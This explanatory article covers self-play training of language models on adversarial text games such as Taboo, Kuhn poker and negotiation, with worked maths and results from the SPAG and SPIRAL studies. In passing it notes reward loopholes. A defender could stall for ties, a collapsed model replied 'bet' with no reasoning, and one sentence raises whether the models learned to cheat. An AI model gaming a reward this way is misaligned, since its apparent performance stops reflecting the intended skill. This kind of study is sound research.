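# Self-play training of language models on adversarial language games

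## What is an adversarial language game, and what is self-play?

An adversarial language game is a two-player game played in text, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and fixed rules determine the winner. In self-play, a model trains on such a game by playing against a current or recent copy of itself, with the result of each game as the reward. Since 2024, several research groups have trained large language models this way on word games, negotiation, and small card and board games written out as text. Most of them hope that practice at the game will also improve the model's reasoning elsewhere, such as on mathematics problems, without anyone having to collect problems with known answers or pay people to rate the model's output. Most of the published experiments use open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so claims about larger models need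 separate evidence.

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample game between two copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, partway through its training. In the game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker holds a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it, while the defender tries to work out the word and name it first. In the sample, the secret word was "credit". The attacker first asked what a shopper usually gets in return for using a card instead of cash, and the defender answered that it was a receipt. The attacker then asked what a good record of paying back debts on time gives a person access to. The defender replied, "That gives me access to credit cards and loans," and lost because it had said the secret word.

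The same network wrote both sides of that conversation. A simple rule-based check then found the secret word in the defender's replies, so the attacker won and scored +1, while the defender scored −1.

A player's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next move. A language model's policy is the model together with its prompt. Given a text describing the game so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the software draws one reply at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore make different moves in the same position, which matters a lot in poker.

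Each copy's *role prompt*, the instructions that come before the conversation, makes it the attacker or the defender. In Cheng and colleagues' set-up, both prompts contain the rules and the history of the game, but only the attacker's contains the secret word. The two copies therefore have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but work from different information.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning the two players' rewards always add up to zero. In the simplest version, players are rewarded only when the game ends. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker and a trading game, scores every move before the last as zero and then gives each player +1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss. Under this scheme, the attacker's idle question about shopping would get as much credit as the question about debts that won the game. Cheng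 and colleagues instead spread the result over the turns, with more weight on the later ones, but the two players' totals still add up to zero.

Liu and colleagues use a single set of weights for both roles instead of training two separate models. This saves memory and makes the game harder as the model improves, because getting better at one role gives the other a stronger opponent. The alternative is a *fixed opponent*, another model that stays the same while the learner improves. In self-play, the two rewards cancel in every game, so the model's average reward across both roles is zero however well it plays. Researchers therefore have to measure its improvement by testing it against a different opponent or on another task.

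Self-play comes from board games. An early success was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Cheng and colleagues name the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero as their inspiration. Cicero, a 2022 system, combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm, and its builders wanted it to play the board game Diplomacy well. Newer work uses the game more as a way to train the model, and researchers judge the result largely by what the model can do outside the game. Schemes in which a model sets itself problems and then solves them, such as *Absolute Zero* (2025) by Zhao and colleagues, are also called self-play, but they differ in that solving a problem does not require an opponent to lose.

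### How the result of a game changes the model

Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to update a model's billions of weights using the single number that a finished game yields. Liu and colleagues build on one such method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. A training step goes roughly as follows.

The current model plays a batch of games against itself. For each game and each role, the software then subtracts a *baseline* from the reward, meaning the reward that this role could expect beforehand. In *SPIRAL* the baseline is a running average: after every game the software keeps 95% of the old value and adds 5% of the newest result. What remains after the subtraction is the *advantage*, which is positive if the player did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Finally the software adjusts the weights so that the replies the player gave in a better-than-expected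 game become a little more probable in the same positions, and the replies from a worse-than-expected game a little less probable. Written out, the direction of the adjustment is the average, over the sampled games, of

Σ A · ∇ log π(reply | position, role)

where the sum runs over the player's turns. Here π(reply | position, role) is the probability that the model gives to the reply it actually produced, ∇ log π is the change to the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and A is the advantage, which sets the size of the push and, through its sign, whether the push goes up or down.

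Subtracting the baseline makes the training updates much less noisy without changing their average direction over many games. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, and the attacker has won nine of its last ten games, so its average reward is 0.8. Another win then has an advantage of only 0.2, while a loss has an advantage of −1.8 because it is more surprising. Without the subtraction, each routine win would reinforce everything the attacker wrote in that game, including pointless questions, with a weight of 1 instead of 0.2.

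The training signal doesn't identify which sentence won the game, so a win rewards all the winner's replies, including the bad ones. These systems need thousands of games to separate good replies from bad, because the only difference is how often they appear in wins. A question that draws out the secret word appears in won games more often than one that doesn't.

In *SPIRAL*, each reply contains written reasoning followed by a move. The game software reads only the move, but the training update applies to the whole reply, so a win also makes the reasoning that led to it more probable. If practice at a card game can change how a model works through an algebra problem, this is most likely how it happens.

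The reward, however, covers nothing except winning. A model could get better at Taboo while its ordinary writing deteriorated, and the game would register no loss. Many systems therefore add a *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler, who gave their names to the measure), a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The measure is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

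with the sum running over the possible outputs y. If the two models agree everywhere, it is zero. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two words, and the trained model has come to prefer one of them by 90% to 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A coefficient of 0.2 turns that into a cost of about 0.07. The trained model can still change its habits under such a penalty, but only where the change earns enough reward to cover the cost.

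The penalty's effect depends on which model is used as the reference. Cheng and colleagues first train their model to imitate games played by GPT-4. During that stage the reference is the original model, and the penalty is meant to keep the model from overfitting to the game and losing its general command of language. During self-play the reference is the copy that played the latest batch of games, so the penalty mainly limits how far the model can move in one round. Over several rounds it can still move far from where it started. Liu and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

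### Best responses and equilibrium in three-card poker

This kind of update makes a model better against the opponent it has just faced, but the model may still play badly against others. Game theory defines this difference precisely, and Kuhn poker, the poker game in the *SPIRAL* training set, is small enough to work through by hand.

Harold Kuhn devised the game in 1950. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second either folds and gives up the ante or calls by putting in a chip too. If the first player checks, the second either checks too or bets one chip, and after a bet the first player must fold or call. Unless somebody folds, the higher card wins. The loser of a hand is down two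 chips if a bet was called and one chip otherwise.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on exploiting weak poker play, lists the following strategy as the second player's half of the game's Nash equilibrium. After a check, the second player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bets with the jack one time in three. Facing a bet, the second player always calls with the king, calls with the queen one time in three, and always folds the jack. Betting the jack is a bluff because the jack can't win a showdown, so the bet gains something only if the other player folds. The first player's half is a family of strategies that bluff with the jack between zero and one-third of the time and adjust how they play the queen and king to match.

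A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the condition as

U_i(σ_i*, σ_−i*) ≥ U_i(σ_i, σ_−i*)

for every player i and every alternative policy σ_i, where U_i is the player's expected reward, the stars mark the equilibrium policies and −i stands for everyone else. To check it for the second player's strategy above, one needs the first player's *best response*, the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. That means going through the first player's cards one at a time, remembering that the opponent is equally likely to hold either of the other two.

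*With the jack*, checking and then folding to any bet loses one chip whatever the opponent holds. Betting also loses one chip on average. An opponent with the queen folds two times in three, when the bettor wins one chip, and calls one time in three, when the bettor loses two, so the bettor averages zero against the queen. An opponent with the king always calls, and the bettor loses two chips.

*With the queen*, a first player who checks and then folds to a bet averages +1/3 against the jack, winning one chip two times in three and losing one to a bluff otherwise. Against the king, the same play loses one chip, so the overall average is −1/3. Calling the bet instead averages +4/3 against the jack, because the player wins two chips from each bluff, and −2 against the king, again averaging −1/3 overall. Betting the queen is worse, averaging −1/2, because it wins one chip when the opponent folds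 the jack and loses two when the opponent calls with the king.

*With the king*, checking and then calling earns 4/3 against the jack and 1 against the queen, an average of 7/6. Betting earns 1 against the jack and 4/3 against the queen, also an average of 7/6.

Each card comes up one time in three, so the first player's best possible average result is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18 of a chip per hand. The second player therefore has an edge of 1/18 of a chip from acting second. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role because of this kind of imbalance. With one shared baseline, an advantage that came from the seat would be counted as skill in the update.

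Now let the second player give up bluffing and always check the jack after a check, with everything else as before.

| First player's card | Line of play | Against the equilibrium strategy | Against a player who never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check, fold to a bet | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | Bet | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Check, fold to a bet | −1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | Check, call a bet | −1/3 | −1/2 |
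| Queen | Bet | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| King | Check, call a bet | 7/6 | 1 |
| King | Bet | 7/6 | 7/6 |

The first player's average with the jack is unchanged. The average with the king is also unchanged, provided the first player bets, since the second player no longer makes a losing bluff with the jack after a check. With the queen, the average rises from −1/3 to 0. The second player now bets after a check only with the king, so the first player can check the queen and fold to any bet without ever folding a winner. The best response now earns (−1 + 0 + 7/6) / 3 = +1/18 per hand. The second player goes from winning 1/18 to losing 1/18, so never bluffing costs 1/9 of a chip per hand.

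That 1/9 is the *exploitability* of the strategy. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define the term as the extra reward an opponent can obtain, relative to equilibrium, by playing the best response:

exploitability(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*

where BR(σ) is the best response to σ, v is what the opponent earns with it and v* is what the opponent earns at equilibrium. In the example that is 1/18 − (−1/18).

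Bluffing too often also makes a player exploitable. If the second player bluffs with the jack a fraction b of the time and otherwise keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the same arithmetic gives an exploitability of |b − 1/3| / 3. This is zero for a player who bluffs with one jack in three, 1/9 for one who never bluffs, and 2/9 for one who bluffs with every jack. Sound play in this game therefore includes some deception, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) makes the same point about its own equilibria.

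A weakness of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. If the first player sticks to an equilibrium strategy, a second player who never bluffs still wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, the same as if it bluffed correctly, because betting with a jack loses as much on average as checking with it against that opponent. A player can therefore get good results against a strong opponent and still have a serious weakness, which is exposed only by an opponent who looks for it.

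Caen and colleagues warn that a best response can be highly exploitable if it rests on a wrong idea of the opponent. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player has adapted to an opponent that never bluffs, and now bets only the king and folds every queen to a bet. A second player who starts bluffing with every jack, and folds the jack and queen to any bet, wins 1/3 of a chip per hand against this policy, six times what it wins at equilibrium. The first player could respond by calling with the queen, which would make the constant bluffing lose money. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

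For small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. Caen and colleagues do so for Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game with 936 distinct situations in which a player may have to act. This isn't possible for Taboo, because a move can be any sentence and nobody can list all the alternatives. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the finished model and measure how much the opponent wins. This can show that a policy is exploitable, but it can't rule that out.

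## How does a model learn by playing Taboo against itself?

Cheng and colleagues presented their method, SPAG (Self-Play from Adversarial language Game), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. A model first imitates games that GPT-4 played against itself. It then plays against a copy of itself and learns from the games that either side wins.

### The rules, and three games

Yao, Zhong and colleagues devised Adversarial Taboo to test whether a language system could hide an intention in conversation, or detect one (*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence*, 2021). In their example, two people play with the hidden word "banana". The attacker asks for a fruit recommendation, the defender suggests an apple, and the attacker steers the conversation toward bananas. The attacker wins if the defender then mentions a banana in passing, but the defender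 can win by announcing that "banana" is the hidden word.

Yao and colleagues wrote the players' strategies by hand and improved the two sides in turn. An attacker that asked directly about the hidden word won 99.5% of its games against a defender that simply answered. When the defender could guess the word once it was confident enough, the attacker's win rate fell to 39.7%. An attacker that instead approached the word through related topics won 70.8%. The same attacker won 55.7% against a defender that held back its best guess and collected evidence over several turns. Self-play training is meant to make each side improve in response to the other without hand-written strategies.

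SPAG changes the rules of the original game slightly. A wrong guess now loses immediately, whereas before it used up the defender's only chance but play went on. A game that reaches the turn limit is now a tie, whereas before the defender had to guess at that point if it hadn't already. The defender guesses with a set phrase, "I know the word! It is", followed by the word. The attacker may talk about anything but loses if it says the word. Self-play games last at most five turns, each with one line from the attacker and one from the defender.

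Cheng and colleagues reproduce several games played by LLaMA-2-7B at different points in its training. In one, the hidden word was "momentum". The attacker asked what physics brings to mind, and the defender listed gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then asked which property keeps a ball moving in the same direction at constant speed. The defender said it was the ball's momentum, so the attacker won.

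In another game the word was "arbitration". The attacker asked how two parties might settle a dispute without going to court, and the defender suggested mediation or negotiation. The attacker then asked for the name of a more formal process in which a neutral third party makes a binding decision. This question was much like the one about the ball, but this time the defender replied with the set phrase and the right word, and won.

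The third word was "panda". The defender asked for more clues twice and guessed correctly on its third turn. If it had kept asking for clues until the fifth turn, the game would have ended in a tie, with both players scoring zero.

A short program can judge all of this. For each hidden word, it lists the plural and forms with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", then searches the players' lines for them. It also looks for the set phrase and checks the guess. It does make mistakes. In one game the hidden word was "vaccine", and the program missed the defender's use of "vaccination", so the defender was able to go on and win. But players can't change the program's verdict by persuasion. Cheng and colleagues chose Taboo partly for this reason, because they thought games such as negotiation need people or a reward model (a model fitted to human judgments) to decide who won.

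The drawback is that the program doesn't check whether the defender's replies make sense. Yao and colleagues used two language models to check that every line was fluent and relevant to the conversation. Without such a check, a defender can avoid losing by answering every question with a request for another hint, because it never says the hidden word. How the update treats ties determines whether training drifts toward this stalling.

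### Copying GPT-4

Cheng and colleagues trained two open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither reliably followed the game's rules, so the researchers first trained them to imitate GPT-4. GPT-4 played one game against itself for each of 30,000 common English words, with a random limit of three to eight turns. Each model then learned to reproduce the winners' lines. The training gave equal weight to the attacker and defender roles, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 kept each model close to its original state.

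When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of GPT-4 games, they found little further benefit beyond about 5,000. That would fit with this stage mainly teaching the format of the game. But the model is still learning from a much stronger model, which AlphaGo Zero did not do, and any reasoning gain from this stage comes partly from copying GPT-4.

### Learning from its own wins

In the self-play stage, a frozen copy of the model plays both roles, with one game for each word on a list of 50,000. The model then trains on this stored batch of games. This is called *offline* learning. Playing new games after every update would be very slow because it requires generating so many conversations. After one pass over the batch, the software copies the updated model and starts again. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds.

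In each round, training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −½ · E_att[ Σ w_t · A_t − β · KL(π ‖ π_old) ] − ½ · E_def[ Σ w_t · A_t − β · KL(π ‖ π_old) ] − α · E_instr[ log π(y | x) ]

E_att is an average over the games the attacker won, summing over the attacker's lines. E_def does the same for the defender. Each role gets half the weight, even if one wins far more often. π is the model in training, and π_old is the frozen copy.

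The factor w_t is an *importance weight*,

w_t = π(line | position, role) / π_old(line | position, role)

Each line in a game is weighted by the ratio of the updated model's probability for it to the frozen copy's, because the frozen copy played the games and the updated model moves away from that copy during training. If the copy gave a question a probability of 0.02 and the updated model gives it 0.03, the updated model would ask it 1.5 times as often, so that line counts 1.5 times.

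A_t is the advantage. A win is worth 1 in total, split among the winner's lines so that each line gets 0.8 times as much as the next. In a three-turn game, the shares are about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. An advantage would normally subtract the reward expected beforehand, but Cheng and colleagues set that expectation to zero in every position, arguing that two copies of one model are equally good players. This is a rough approximation, because the two sides' chances are no longer even once the attacker has almost given the word away, and the roles may not be equally hard to begin with. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won fairly often as the defender but struggled as the attacker.

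The KL penalty, measured here from the frozen copy, has a coefficient β of 0.2. The last term, with α set to 0.5, mixes in ordinary training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers generated by GPT-3. This is meant to keep the model from getting worse at other tasks as it learns Taboo.

### Why the losing lines are missing

The loss leaves out the losing player's moves. In principle it should include them, with negative advantages, but Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages made training unstable and could damage the model's command of language. The game treats a whole line as one move, but the model produces it a word or part of a word at a time. If a defender loses because its sentence about the moving ball ends in "momentum", the update would lower the probability of the entire sentence, including the good English before the last word. Other sentences would then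 become more probable, and nothing in the loss ensures that these are better sentences rather than garbled ones.

The solution came from ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), an earlier method that trains a model only on its outputs that score above a threshold. A threshold of zero keeps only the winners' lines, all of which have positive advantages. At the start of a round, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every importance weight is 1. At that point, the game part of the update is the same as the imitation stage, except that it uses the model's own wins instead of GPT-4's and gives more weight to later lines.

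So SPAG does not follow the plain gradient of the objective that Cheng and colleagues write down for the game, which is

max_μ min_ν E[R]

Here μ is the attacker's policy, ν is the defender's, and R is the attacker's reward. The attacker tries to maximize the expected reward, and the defender tries to minimize it. The plain gradient for this objective would also use the losers' lines.

How much difference does this make? Less than one might think, as long as there are no ties. Probabilities add up to one, so making the winning replies more likely makes the others less likely. Leave aside the extra weight on later lines and the importance weights, and count a win as 1 and everything else as 0. The average update for one role is then

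E[ 1(win) · Σ ∇ log π(line | position, role) ] = ∇ P(win)

which is the direction that raises the role's probability of winning fastest. (Averaging over won games only, as SPAG does, changes the size of this update but not its direction.) With rewards of +1 and −1, the plain gradient is ∇[P(win) − P(loss)]. If every game has a winner, P(loss) is 1 − P(win), and the two updates point the same way.

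Because of ties, the filtered update is not equivalent to the zero-sum game. In the zero-sum game, a tie is worth 0 and a loss −1, so a defender in trouble should play for a tie. In the filtered update, ties and losses both contribute nothing, so a tie is as bad as a loss for both players and the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. A defender that endlessly asks for hints would do well under the written rules by guaranteeing itself a tie, but SPAG never reinforces such a game. This probably makes for better conversations, but it also means that theorems about zero-sum games don't automatically apply to what SPAG optimizes.

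### How much self-play added

Cheng and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of science, logic or common sense. They summarized the eight scores with a geometric mean, the eighth root of their product. Both models are old and weak by 2026 standards, so the differences between training stages are more informative than the scores themselves.

| Stage of training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
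|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Imitation, then three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA-2-7B gained 3.41 points in total. Imitation accounts for 1.05 of them, and the control in the third row, which had the instruction data but no self-play, gained another 0.98. Subtracting both leaves 1.38 points, or about 40% of the total, attributable to self-play. For Baichuan-2-13B, the same subtraction leaves 0.95 of 2.54 points, or 37%.

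Even these shares may be too high, because the self-play loss includes instruction data in every round, so the final models had trained on such data three times. Cheng and colleagues compare the control with the model after one round, which suggests that the control trained on instruction data once. In that like-for-like comparison, self-play is ahead by only 0.49 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.29 for Baichuan-2-13B. The later gains come from more games and more instruction data together.

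There is some evidence that the extra instruction data didn't cause the self-play models' steady improvement. Cheng and colleagues also trained the base models on Alpaca alone for three passes, and neither improved steadily. LLaMA-2-7B scored 48.61, then 50.82, then 50.08, while Baichuan-2-13B got worse with every pass, ending at 51.79. However, these runs started from the base models rather than the imitation models, so they don't rule out the extra data as the cause. Three passes on Alpaca after imitation would have been a better control.

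The gains are at least widespread. After the third round of self-play, LLaMA-2-7B scored higher than its control on all eight benchmarks, and Baichuan-2-13B did so on seven. The largest gain was 2.16 points, for Baichuan-2-13B on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension. Fifteen improvements out of sixteen would be surprising if the differences were only test noise, but the published tables give one number per model and don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. Baichuan-2-13B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.00 as a base model to 57.75.

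It's less clear why practice at Taboo should help with such tests. In *SPIRAL* the model writes out its reasoning before each move, and a win reinforces that reasoning. SPAG's players write only their lines in the conversation, and the prompt for GPT-4's defender even included an instruction not to reveal its thinking. Any skill that carried over to the tests must therefore have come from training on the lines themselves. Perhaps repeatedly connecting descriptions with words, over tens of thousands of topics, helps the model answer short questions, but the experiments don't test this.

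### Better players, but against whom?

The models also improved at the game. Cheng and colleagues had them play GPT-4 on 168 words for everyday objects, twice per word with the roles swapped, and counted a tie as half a win. The models' average win rate rose with each round of self-play. When models from different rounds played each other, defenders from later rounds were harder to beat.

Games and the players' lines also became shorter during training. The reward encourages short games because a win is worth 1 regardless of the game's length, so each line gets a larger share of the reward when the win is quick.

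GPT-4 is a fixed opponent here, and a familiar one because the models began by copying its games. As with the Kuhn poker player who never bluffs, a model can do well against such an opponent and still have a serious weakness. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a new opponent to look for such a weakness, and they leave open whether their models had learned to bluff or cheat.

### Does the game have to be adversarial?

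Cheng and colleagues ran the same procedure with two guessing games in which neither player tries to trick the other. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Guess My City works the same way with cities but also allows open questions. LLaMA-2-7B learned each game from 20,000 GPT-4 dialogues and then had one round of self-play with 10,000 games.

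The model scored 47.79 after self-play on 20 Questions and 48.78 after self-play on Guess My City. Both scores are below the untrained model's 49.17 and well below the 51.69 reached after one round of Taboo. Cheng and colleagues take the comparison as support for adversarial games.

But the games differ in other ways besides whether the players compete. Taboo covered a vocabulary of 50,000 words, while Guess My City covered only cities. Cheng and colleagues think this narrow range of topics probably explains why self-play at Guess My City made the model worse than imitation alone, which had scored 49.46. The Taboo model also trained on about five times as many self-play games.

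With 20 Questions, most of the decline in scores came before self-play started. Imitation alone lowered the model's mean score to 46.43, with MMLU falling from 45.80 to 36.93. One round of self-play then raised the mean by 1.36 points, almost as much as the 1.47 points from the first round of Taboo. Both rounds included instruction data, so neither gain can be attributed to the game alone. Still, the gain with 20 Questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-play helps only when the players are opponents.

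Wang and colleagues provide a better test of that idea, though on a different kind of benchmark. They trained two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate games of Taboo, 20 Questions, Guess My City and a cooperative game of their own. About 23,000 of their 32,000 Taboo dialogues were the GPT-4 games that Cheng and colleagues had released. In the cooperative game, a speaker names an object's features one at a time, and a listener tries to pick the object from a known set in as few turns as possible. To play well, each player has to think about how the other will reason. Wang and colleagues then tested the models on seven games from γ-Bench, a collection of game-theory problems that includes an auction and the division of a sum of money.

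| Games imitated | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 55.19 | 55.09 |
| Guess My City | 53.37 | 55.24 |
| Taboo | 56.47 | 58.03 |
| Cooperative object game | 56.54 | 58.50 |

Taboo again did better than the two guessing games. But the cooperative game did slightly better than Taboo on both models, which suggests that the benefit comes from having to anticipate another player, whether an opponent or a partner.

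The improvement over the untrained models is less certain than the ranking. Llama-3-8B started at about 52, so Taboo raised its score by more than 4 points. For Qwen3-14B, Wang and colleagues report a starting average of 51.49, but the seven individual scores they list average 57.75. If the individual scores are right, imitating Taboo added about 0.3 points instead of 6.5, and imitating either guessing game lowered the model's average.

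Wang and colleagues also followed imitation with self-play at Taboo, using PPO and GRPO, policy-gradient methods that can learn from losses as well as wins. PPO raised the γ-Bench average from 56.47 to 56.67 for Llama-3-8B and from 58.03 to 59.91 for Qwen3-14B, and GRPO added about 1.2 points to each. Their own method, which adjusts each update for the opponent's likely response in its next update, reached 59.13 and 61.66. None of these methods broke down on Taboo, although GRPO often did on the cooperative game. The instability that led Cheng and colleagues to discard losing lines may therefore have come as much from their models and form of update as from the game.

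These results extend the evidence for Taboo training to newer models, but they don't test SPAG's main claim. Cheng and colleagues claimed that practice at Taboo improves reasoning on tests that involve no opponent, and Wang and colleagues did not run those tests. γ-Bench measures how well a model plays other strategic games, and it would not be very surprising if practice at one game helped with another.

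## What changes when the opponent is updated at every step?

In SPAG, a frozen copy of the model plays 50,000 games before a newer copy replaces it. SPIRAL replaces the opponent after every update. Liu and colleagues released SPIRAL in June 2025, and their paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

A run has 400 steps. At each step, the current model plays both sides of a batch of games, and the software updates all the model's weights using 128 turns from those games. The updated model then plays the next batch, which makes this *online* learning. A full run uses 51,200 turns, probably from fewer than 10,000 games, compared with 150,000 games in SPAG's three rounds. It still takes 25 hours on eight H100 processors, because the model has to write out its reasoning at every turn.

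The three games differ in what the players know. Players can see the whole board in tic-tac-toe, but they can't see the opponent's card in Kuhn poker. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources such as wood and gold, which they value differently, and each tries to raise the value of what it holds. A player who makes an illegal move in any of the three loses the game.

At first, that last rule decides most games. Liu and colleagues start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a *base model*, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Its first games last 1.69 moves on average, but a win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves and a single hand of Kuhn poker takes at least two. By step 128 the average is 7.63 moves. Much of the early training must therefore teach the model to state a legal move in the required format, which could also help on a mathematics test.

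### A separate baseline for each seat

SPIRAL's main technical addition is its separate baseline for each role, which Liu and colleagues call *role-conditioned advantage estimation*, or RAE. In a run with several games, each role has its own baseline in each game. With G for the game, p for the role and R_p for that player's reward, the formulas are

b_{G,p} ← 0.95 · b_{G,p} + 0.05 · R_p

A_{G,p} = R_p − b_{G,p}

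Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%. Its average reward is 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. Once the baselines have settled at those values, the advantages are as follows, ignoring the small shift in the baselines that each new result causes.

| Result | First player's advantage | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 0.6 | −0.6 |
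| Draw | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second player wins | −1.4 | 1.4 |

With separate baselines, the update treats a draw as worse than expected for the first player and better than expected for the second. A single shared baseline would stay near zero because the two rewards cancel, so draws would have no effect. The average advantage would be +0.4 for the first player's turns and −0.4 for the second's. These constant offsets cancel out over very many games, but they add noise in a batch of 128 turns. In this example, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage from 0.8 to 0.64.

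The imbalance can also change during training. In Liu and colleagues' self-play games, the first player won 42.7% of the time at the start and 62.4% at the end. A running-average baseline can follow this change if it is updated on enough games. With a decay of 0.95, it takes about 14 games to move halfway to a new value. *GameSmith* (2026), which applies RAE to a large collection of machine-written games, reports that scores fell below their starting point by step 40 and recovered only at the end of the run, because each baseline was updated on too few games.

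### When the model stops writing out its reasoning

Without RAE, training broke down. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters per reply to almost none, until a typical reply contained an empty reasoning section followed by the word "bet". Its score fell from 35% to 12% on mathematics and from 44% to 40% on general reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues put the start of the collapse at step 100, 150 or 200 in different parts of the paper, perhaps because the measures didn't all fall at the same time.

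They attribute the collapse to noisy updates, which they think swing the model between extreme strategies until it settles on very short replies. This explanation seems incomplete. If the first player wins 62.4% of games and there are no draws, its average reward is about 0.25, and subtracting that average reduces the average squared advantage by only 6%. The imbalance may be larger in individual games than overall, but it's still surprising that such a small correction prevents a total collapse.

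The reward probably contributes to the collapse. Kuhn poker offers only a few decisions, and a model can learn to fold a jack without writing out its reasoning. A short reply that wins earns as much as a long one, and SPIRAL has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior. The collapse is also hard to reverse. Once the model writes "bet" with near certainty, it hardly ever samples anything else, so training has no better alternative to reinforce. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that the updates shrank almost to zero.

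The collapse shows that a model can play the game adequately without the reasoning it needs for mathematics, but not that the game had taught it any mathematics. A model that stops writing out its working will do badly on a mathematics test whatever it learned before.

### Opponents that stand still

To test whether the opponent must also learn, Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on Kuhn poker against three fixed opponents: a program that picks random legal moves, Mistral-Small-3, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. They kept the number of steps and the other settings the same.

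Training against the random program failed completely. That program never makes an illegal move, so the learner can win only by playing an entire game without making one either. If the model got each move right half the time, it would get through five moves in about 3% of games. In self-play, both copies make mistakes and the first to make one loses, so the model has wins to learn from right away.

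Gemini occasionally makes illegal moves, so the learner can win some games. It won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. (These are all multiples of one-eighth, so the test may have used only a few games.) But its reasoning scores levelled off. On eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in general reasoning, the model trained against Gemini averaged 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0. The model trained against Mistral averaged 29.6, and the model trained by self-play on the same game averaged 43.4.

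Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's particular habits, whereas a model trained against a learning opponent has to keep finding better strategies. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent's learning. Unlike Gemini, a copy of the model both learns and is always about as strong as the learner. Testing an opponent of equal strength that stayed frozen for a while, as in SPAG, would separate these two differences, but the four settings they compare don't include one.

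Having an equally strong opponent certainly matters at the beginning. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a win probability of p, the variance of the reward is 4p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one-half and zero when the model always loses. The early losses against Gemini may even do harm. Until the baseline falls toward −1, every loss has a negative advantage, so the update lowers the probability of whatever the model wrote. Cheng and colleagues found that this kind of update could damage a model's command of language. But a lack of wins can't explain the rest of the run, because the model had reached a win rate of 37.5% by step 128, and at that rate the variance is already 94% of its maximum.

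Training against Gemini also didn't lower every score. The model's mathematics average fell from 32.4 to 29.4, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, rose from 47.2 to 55.5. Overfitting to one poker opponent doesn't obviously explain both changes.

With self-play, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the opponent keeps pace, but two copies that had both stopped improving would also score about even, and an even score is weak evidence of equilibrium. In the run on all three games, the win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%, which is better evidence of progress.

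### What carried over to other games

Liu and colleagues trained a specialist on each of three games, then had the specialists play one another at those games and at new ones. Each specialist did best at its own game, with win rates of 57.5% for tic-tac-toe, 64.2% for poker and 62.7% for negotiation. The tic-tac-toe specialist also did best at Snake, in which players steer around a grid, and the negotiation specialist did best at a game of questioning and deceit.

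The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, while the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. In Pig Dice, a player can keep rolling to collect points but loses the turn's points if they roll a one. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a skill with probabilities that carried over from poker. However, one bad habit might explain a gap this large, since a player that never stops rolling will almost never score.

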